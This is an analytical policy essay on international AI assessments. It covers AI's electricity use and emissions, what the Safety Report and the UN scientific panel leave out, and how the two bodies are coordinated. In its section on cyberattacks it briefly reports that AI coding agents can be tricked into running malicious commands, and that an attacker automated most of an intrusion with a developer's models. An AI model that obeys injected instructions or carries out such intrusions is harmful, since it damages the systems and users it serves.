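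The 2025 Safety Report estimated AI's share of data centres' energy use at 10–28%. The two ranges measure slightly different things, because ordinary data centres also run some AI, but both suggest that AI used less than half of the electricity. AI's share of the growth is larger. If AI-focused centres used 28% of data centres' electricity in 2025, tripling their consumption would account for nearly 60% of the growth that the IEA expects by 2030.

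News reports often blur the distinction between AI's electricity use and that of data centres as a whole. *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint* (Wright, 2026) reports a UN study's finding that data centres used more electricity in 2025 than all but ten countries. This sounds much more alarming than 1.7% of global electricity use, though the two are compatible, and it includes email and streaming as well as AI.

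The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the global electricity sector's emissions. That doubling implies about 175 million tonnes now. *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026) cites IEA figures that coal supplies about 30% of data centres' electricity and gas 26%. At the emission rates given earlier, this mix emits about 0.4 kg per kWh, or just under 200 million tonnes for 485 TWh, a rough estimate similar to the implied figure.

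### From one query to a year's demand

A simple text query uses very little energy. The IEA calculates that if AI answered every conventional internet search with a simple text response, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. But generating video, solving problems step by step or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

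If a billion people each make ten requests a day, and a simple request takes 0.3 Wh including cooling, the yearly energy total depends almost entirely on how many requests are heavy tasks and how much energy each of those tasks uses.

| Requests that are heavy tasks | Energy per heavy task | Yearly demand |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.1 TWh |
| 5% | 30 Wh (100 times a simple request) | 6.5 TWh |
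| 5% | 300 Wh (1,000 times) | 56 TWh |
| 20% | 300 Wh (1,000 times) | 220 TWh |

The first row is 10 billion requests a day × 0.3 Wh × 365 days, or about 0.2% of data centres' consumption in 2025. The last row comes to about 45%. Two experts who agree on how much energy a simple question uses could therefore disagree 200-fold about the total. None of the rows includes training or chip manufacturing.

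Forecasts are also uncertain because efficiency changes quickly. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Another such fall would cut the figure in the last row to 22 TWh if people's use of AI stayed the same, but it probably would not.

### Damage outside the data centre

Schön and colleagues think that measuring AI's electricity and water use misses the larger danger, which they call systemic environmental risks. These are harms that arise mainly from building AI into the economy, society and infrastructure, rather than from AI's direct use of resources. The harms can spread from one sector to another, and some may be irreversible.

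They analyse these risks on three levels. The first is the conditions under which companies develop AI, such as concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy. The second is the mechanisms that amplify harm, such as path dependence, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse. For example, the IEA estimates that on-site gas generators with a capacity of 15–27 gigawatts may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Once companies have paid for such plants, they have a reason to keep running them. The third level is the resulting damage, including depleted resources, pollution and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

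Oil and gas is one of their three case studies, alongside farming and waste management. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI helps an oil company extract an extra 10 million barrels a year. Burning them would emit about 4.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as generating nearly 11 TWh of electricity with data centres' current mix of fuels. An estimate of AI's electricity use would not include these emissions. The net increase in emissions would be smaller if other producers extracted less as a result, but nobody can directly observe what they would otherwise have done.

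Schön and colleagues give a useful account of how damage could spread but little evidence of how much damage AI causes. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol, and one author selected the sources. They interviewed six experts, two for each case study, and say the cases are illustrations and cannot show how common the effects are. They acknowledge that their focus on risks may make them appear pessimistic about technology. They propose requiring life-cycle assessments before companies release models, so their work is partly advocacy.

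### Whether AI will save more energy than it uses

Many people who promote AI claim that it will cut more emissions elsewhere than it causes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. The comparison is rough because much of the saving would be in fuel and heat rather than electricity.

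Data centres are already using electricity, whereas the estimated savings depend on people removing the barriers to these uses of AI. Energy companies told the IEA that their main obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Policies that open up electricity data, which developers need to build such tools, cover only 10% of global electricity consumption.

Rebound effects, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, could also reduce the savings. If route-planning software cuts a delivery firm's fuel use per parcel by 10%, and lower prices lead customers to order 5% more parcels, total fuel use falls by only 5.5%. If they order 12% more, total fuel use rises slightly.

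AI's own energy use fits this pattern. If energy per task fell by 90% in 2025 while consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, people must have run about fifteen times as many tasks of the same kind. But major developers reported only a threefold rise in active users, so each user probably made more requests or more demanding ones. Training accounts for some of the increase. Not all of the growth is a rebound, because many people would have started using AI without the efficiency gains.

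Economic growth would cause a further rebound. The IEA estimates that growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Combined with a 3% saving, the net effect could range from roughly 2% less energy use to 1% more, before counting data centres. This range is approximate because the percentages refer to slightly different totals. The agency also expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

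AI might also help indirectly through research. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research drew on more than 30 experts and an analysis of 8,500 scientific articles to argue that AI could speed up work on climate change and biodiversity. Faster research cuts emissions only if governments and companies act on the results.

The evidence does not support a confident claim that AI will raise or cut emissions overall. An assessment could report measured effects in factories and power grids separately from model predictions for the whole economy.

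### Governments and campaigners who pressed for the subject

Environmental work on AI began before the Safety Report. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, the Global Partnership on AI published *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment*, a workshop report from a project on the subject.

The subject received its widest support from governments at the Paris summit in February 2025. The main statement made sustainability a priority, and France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for sustainable AI at the summit.

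UN officials took up the issue in 2026. *UN Scientists* (2026), an article from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), publicised a warning that AI's growing footprint could strain the planet's natural resources. Later in June, Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which companies would measure and disclose their carbon emissions, water use and land use. According to St. John, he also asked them to run their facilities on renewable electricity by 2030. Institutions in China and India also took an interest. Fudan University's China Institute and the Pahle India Foundation worked with the Nature and People Foundation on *AI and Environment* (2026), a white paper from July.

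Türkiye then made AI's footprint a priority for COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November. CNA's *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority* (2026) quotes the hosts as saying "we must openly discuss AI's growing energy consumption". Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* (2026) lists an Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge among the initiatives. According to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026), the pledge asks countries to support AI but power it sustainably.

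In *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels announced protests by local communities in many European countries and called for an immediate moratorium on large new data centres.

Most of these groups asked for disclosure, clean power or a halt to construction, and few asked for a chapter in an assessment. But their demands depend on facts that an assessment could supply. A government that signs the Antalya pledge, for instance, needs to know how much electricity its AI industry uses before it can say whether the supply is sustainable.

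### Whether the environment belongs in an assessment of AI

One argument for leaving the environment out is that the damage comes from buildings, power stations and mines, not from what a model can do. A data centre that streams films damages the climate in the same way as one that trains a chatbot. Bengio's team also lacks the IEA's energy economists, satellite tracking of construction sites and models of the whole energy system. If data centres account for only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, climate scientists may reasonably worry more about coal plants and steelworks.

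Infrastructure and capability are more closely linked than this suggests. The IEA names changing model capabilities, along with efficiency and the number of users, as an uncertain influence on AI's energy demand. If agents learn to work alone for days, many more requests could become heavy tasks like those in the table above. The experts who assess agents' abilities therefore have information that energy forecasters need.

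Energy agencies also cannot assess what companies do not disclose. The IEA asks for more systematic reporting of energy use, and Schön and colleagues blame corporate secrecy for their lack of precise figures. They note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite greater efficiency and more purchases of renewable energy. This company-wide total does not show how much of the rise is due to AI. An assessment team cannot force disclosure either, but it can record which companies publish comparable figures.

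The other argument for inclusion is fairness. Hale (2026), in *'Some places carry the costs and other places capture the benefits'*, reports the UN's concern that the places harmed are often not the ones that benefit. A town near a mine or a data centre may have no say over it and gain little from chatbots. Global averages don't show these local effects, since a new data centre can strain a local grid or water supply even if all data centres together use a small share of the world's electricity.

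Assessments also need careful evidence on local costs, because these vary. eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026) mentions anger in communities whose power bills have soared. The IEA explains that extra demand can raise prices where supply is tight but lower them where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. A minister deciding on a new data centre would need to know which situation applies locally.

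An assessment of AI could cite the IEA's totals instead of repeating its work, and spend a few pages on what AI experts can add, such as how much energy agents might use under each scenario for 2030, which developers disclose their training and water use, and where the measured savings come from.

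## Does dividing the work between several assessments leave gaps?

An assessment of AI can leave the electricity use of data centres to the IEA because the IEA measures it. Leaving a topic to others creates a gap if nobody else covers it. In 2023 UK officials left bias and mass automation to other forums. In 2025 Bengio wrote that topics such as biased hiring software and autonomous weapons were "covered in other fora", but did not name any. A year later Bengio and colleagues named the UN panel among the assessments that would consider human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

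The 2026 version of the claim points to a more inclusive body than the 2023 one did. Countries such as Kenya had no seat in several of the bodies that UK officials cited, while every UN member can hear the panel present its findings. But Bengio's team was relying on work that had not started. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, about a month after the Safety Report came out. It then had roughly four months to produce its first report.

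### One assessment or two

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on the future of international assessments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on the workshop to argue that no single process could do everything governments wanted. Wide participation gives findings political weight but slows the work. Peer-reviewed research is more rigorous, but companies often hold the newest data on AI.

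Scope created a similar conflict. They expected a narrow report to frustrate countries that worried more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, including China, France and low-income countries. They thought a broad report would give governments more to disagree about, and might lead the UK and the United States to complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. The Paris summit confirmed the prediction about France. The prediction about the United States did not hold, because the administration that took office in 2025 thought governments already talked too much about risk.

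Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports:

- The UN would cover a broad range of risks and benefits over a cycle of several years. Governments would help to write the report, much as they do at the IPCC, because officials who have argued over the evidence together are more likely to act on it.
- A separate body would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions.

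They advised against giving both reports to the UN, where the political process could compromise the scientific one. But if only one process were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable. Their Carnegie colleagues Klein and Patrick (2024) had already predicted that AI governance as a whole would become a "regime complex", meaning several institutions with no single one in charge.

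### What governments built instead

Governments now have a broad UN report and a narrow independent one, but the UN panel does not work as Pouget and colleagues recommended in their Carnegie paper. Its 40 experts write a report every year, and governments do not approve the text. The panel is closer to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which Pouget and colleagues considered a poor model for AI. They thought light government involvement suited radiation partly because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win governments over.

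The first half of that warning has not come true so far, since the panel described loss of control in stronger terms than Bengio's team had. It is harder to tell after one report whether governments will use the panel's findings.

Pouget and colleagues also wanted a permanent international host for the narrow report. They considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council (a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies), but found drawbacks in each. The Safety Report still has a British secretariat, shared with Mila.

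The experience of older panels supports the choice of a yearly UN report. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and that of its biodiversity counterpart at three. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, agents that could handle half-hour tasks when work on a six-year report began would handle tasks of about 600 hours by the time it was published. A slow cycle would do less damage to a chapter on hiring discrimination or copyright, where the evidence changes less quickly.

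In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University wrote that a global assessment can also miss local conditions, and that a country with little AI has little exposure to its risks. Fournier-Tombs suggested that observatories run by the OECD and UNESCO could collect national data for the panel, or that countries could report on themselves, although self-reports vary in quality and often arrive late. Authors would also need a method they could repeat each year, so that people could compare the results and see whether a policy had worked. Bengio's team dropped its chapter on bias after one full edition, which broke that series.

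### Four cases in the current reports

The claim that others cover the rest is easiest to test on particular harms.

| Case | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Fullest treatment in any of the main assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool built for one task | outside the scope | a few general sentences on discrimination | none beyond a brief mention |
| Copyright in training data | chapter dropped | two passing mentions | chapter in the 2025 Safety Report |
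| AI-assisted cyberattack by criminals | chapter | parts of two sections and a long box | 2026 Safety Report |
| The same attack by an army | partly, through state-linked hackers | outside the mandate | 2026 Safety Report |

None of these assessments would tell an official how often AI hiring tools discriminate or which audits detect it. The Safety Report leaves out hiring tools along with the rest of narrow AI, and the OECD's experts mention hiring software only as an example. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could have gone further, because its mandate includes task-specific systems. Its members wrote that evidence is growing that poorly designed or tested AI can contribute to discriminatory outcomes, and cited a 2020 paper on hiring algorithms among their sources. They also noted that biased AI can lead to discrimination, often against marginalised people, but neither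 passage mentions hiring.

The type of software also affects what the official can find. In 2025, the Safety Report's chapter on bias would have been relevant if an employer used a chatbot to rank applicants, but a simple scoring program that did the same job was outside the report's scope. The 2026 edition has no chapter on bias.

The 2025 edition had a chapter of about five pages on copyright, and no assessment has updated it. Bengio's team also did not include copyright in the broader concerns it listed when it pointed to the UN panel, although the list was not meant to be complete. Courts and legislators are dealing with copyright country by country, which may be enough to settle disputes but does not give governments a common account of how developers use protected works or what this costs authors.

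Both current reports cover criminals' use of AI in attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools for attackers. In November 2025 one developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues also explain that nobody knows whether AI has made attacks more frequent, because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks.

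The UN panel's evidence is more recent than the Safety Report's, which ended in December 2025. The panel reports that AI agents' success rate on a test of reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year, and that attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Having both assessments is more useful here than having one, because the Safety Report found no reports of a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and the Hugging Face break-in made that finding out of date the following July.

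An army could exploit the same flaws with the same model. The Safety Report's chapter describes groups linked to governments that use AI to study published vulnerabilities, evade detection and write hacking tools, so it covers much of the technical danger. But the chapter is about what attackers can do with AI, and readers would need other sources to learn how armed forces plan to use such attacks or how an attack could escalate a conflict.

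The UN panel's general findings on software flaws apply to any attacker, but the panel cannot examine how militaries use those flaws. Investigators often need months to establish who carried out an attack, and sometimes never find out. Until they know, the panel may not be able to tell whether the attack was military and therefore outside its mandate.

### Why the UN panel leaves out military AI

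The UN General Assembly limited the panel's activities to the "non-military domain" and added that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". Both phrases appear in the preamble of resolution 79/325 rather than in its numbered decisions, and the resolution defines neither. The panel's members treat them as a firm limit.

They also applied the limit to military misuse of chemical and biological technologies, which the resolution does not mention, so their list of evidence gaps refers only to "non-State actors". This leaves out a large part of the danger, since the largest known biological weapons programmes belonged to states. They could have read the limit more strictly and dropped the subject altogether, because research that helps a terrorist could also help an army. They could also have read it more loosely and included state programmes, because a biological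 attack mostly threatens civilians.

The General Assembly gave no reason for excluding military AI from the panel's work. The exclusion may have helped the resolution pass without a vote, because governments guard military plans closely. An assessment based on published research would also have had little to work with, and the UN already discusses the subject separately. Eight months earlier, in the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities. That resolution came through the Assembly's disarmament committee and is not among the six earlier resolutions that the panel's resolution recalls by number.

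Outside the Assembly, governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023.

Bengio was right that other forums take up autonomous weapons, but diplomats meet there to negotiate or exchange views, which is a poor substitute for an assessment. The UN panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. It cannot examine military uses, so no standing UN body regularly assesses them.

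### What each arrangement costs

With separate assessments, each team can easily assume that the other will cover a subject, which may explain why copyright was dropped. That assumption does not explain the lack of attention to the hiring tool, because the UN panel had a mandate for all non-military AI and still did not devote a sentence to the subject. A single broad report would face the same limits of space and expertise, and its authors would also have to choose what to cover.

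An integrated assessment can also be quick. The 2025 Safety Report covered thirteen risks, from copyright to biological weapons, a little over a year after governments commissioned it. The IPCC takes far longer partly because its drafts go through extensive review and 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. But breadth makes the treatment of each topic thinner, as the UN panel's first report shows. Bengio and colleagues had about seven pages for cyberattacks alone, while the panel had about 18 for the detailed findings in all seven of its domains.

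Having two reports also lets governments choose the one that suits them. A minister who wants urgent action on loss of control can cite the UN panel's stronger wording, while an opponent can cite the more cautious Safety Report. With one report, they would at least be arguing about the same wording. But governments may weaken wording they have to agree on, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

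There is little sign so far that governments choose between the Safety Report and the UN panel. The United States, the most prominent critic, declined to back the Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's members in the same month. Having both also means that governments would still have one if the other lost its support. The UN panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and the Safety Report depends heavily on the British government.

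### One person at the head of both

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so he knows what each leaves out. Hoda Heidari, who helped write the 2025 Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, who advised on it as India's nominee, are also members of the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing experts to keep two reports coordinated.

Bengio's role in both assessments has not closed the gaps on hiring and copyright. He and his writing team decide what goes into the Safety Report, but he is one of 40 members on the panel and cannot make it take up a subject the report leaves out. His dual role also makes the two choices of subject less independent, because a subject he underrates has a weaker advocate in both places.

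A written agreement would help more. Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum setting out what each side covers and how the UN would use the other report, without tying their publication dates or findings together. The most useful part would be a public list of subjects, with the team responsible for each and the date of its next update, so that readers could see that no team was covering copyright.

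Governments could ask the panel to cover some of the missing subjects. Its list of possible briefs includes neither hiring nor copyright, but the list is open and the panel's members have offered to take on tasks from member states. Adding military AI would require the General Assembly to change the terms it set for the panel, and its next planned opportunity to do so is the review of the Global Digital Compact.
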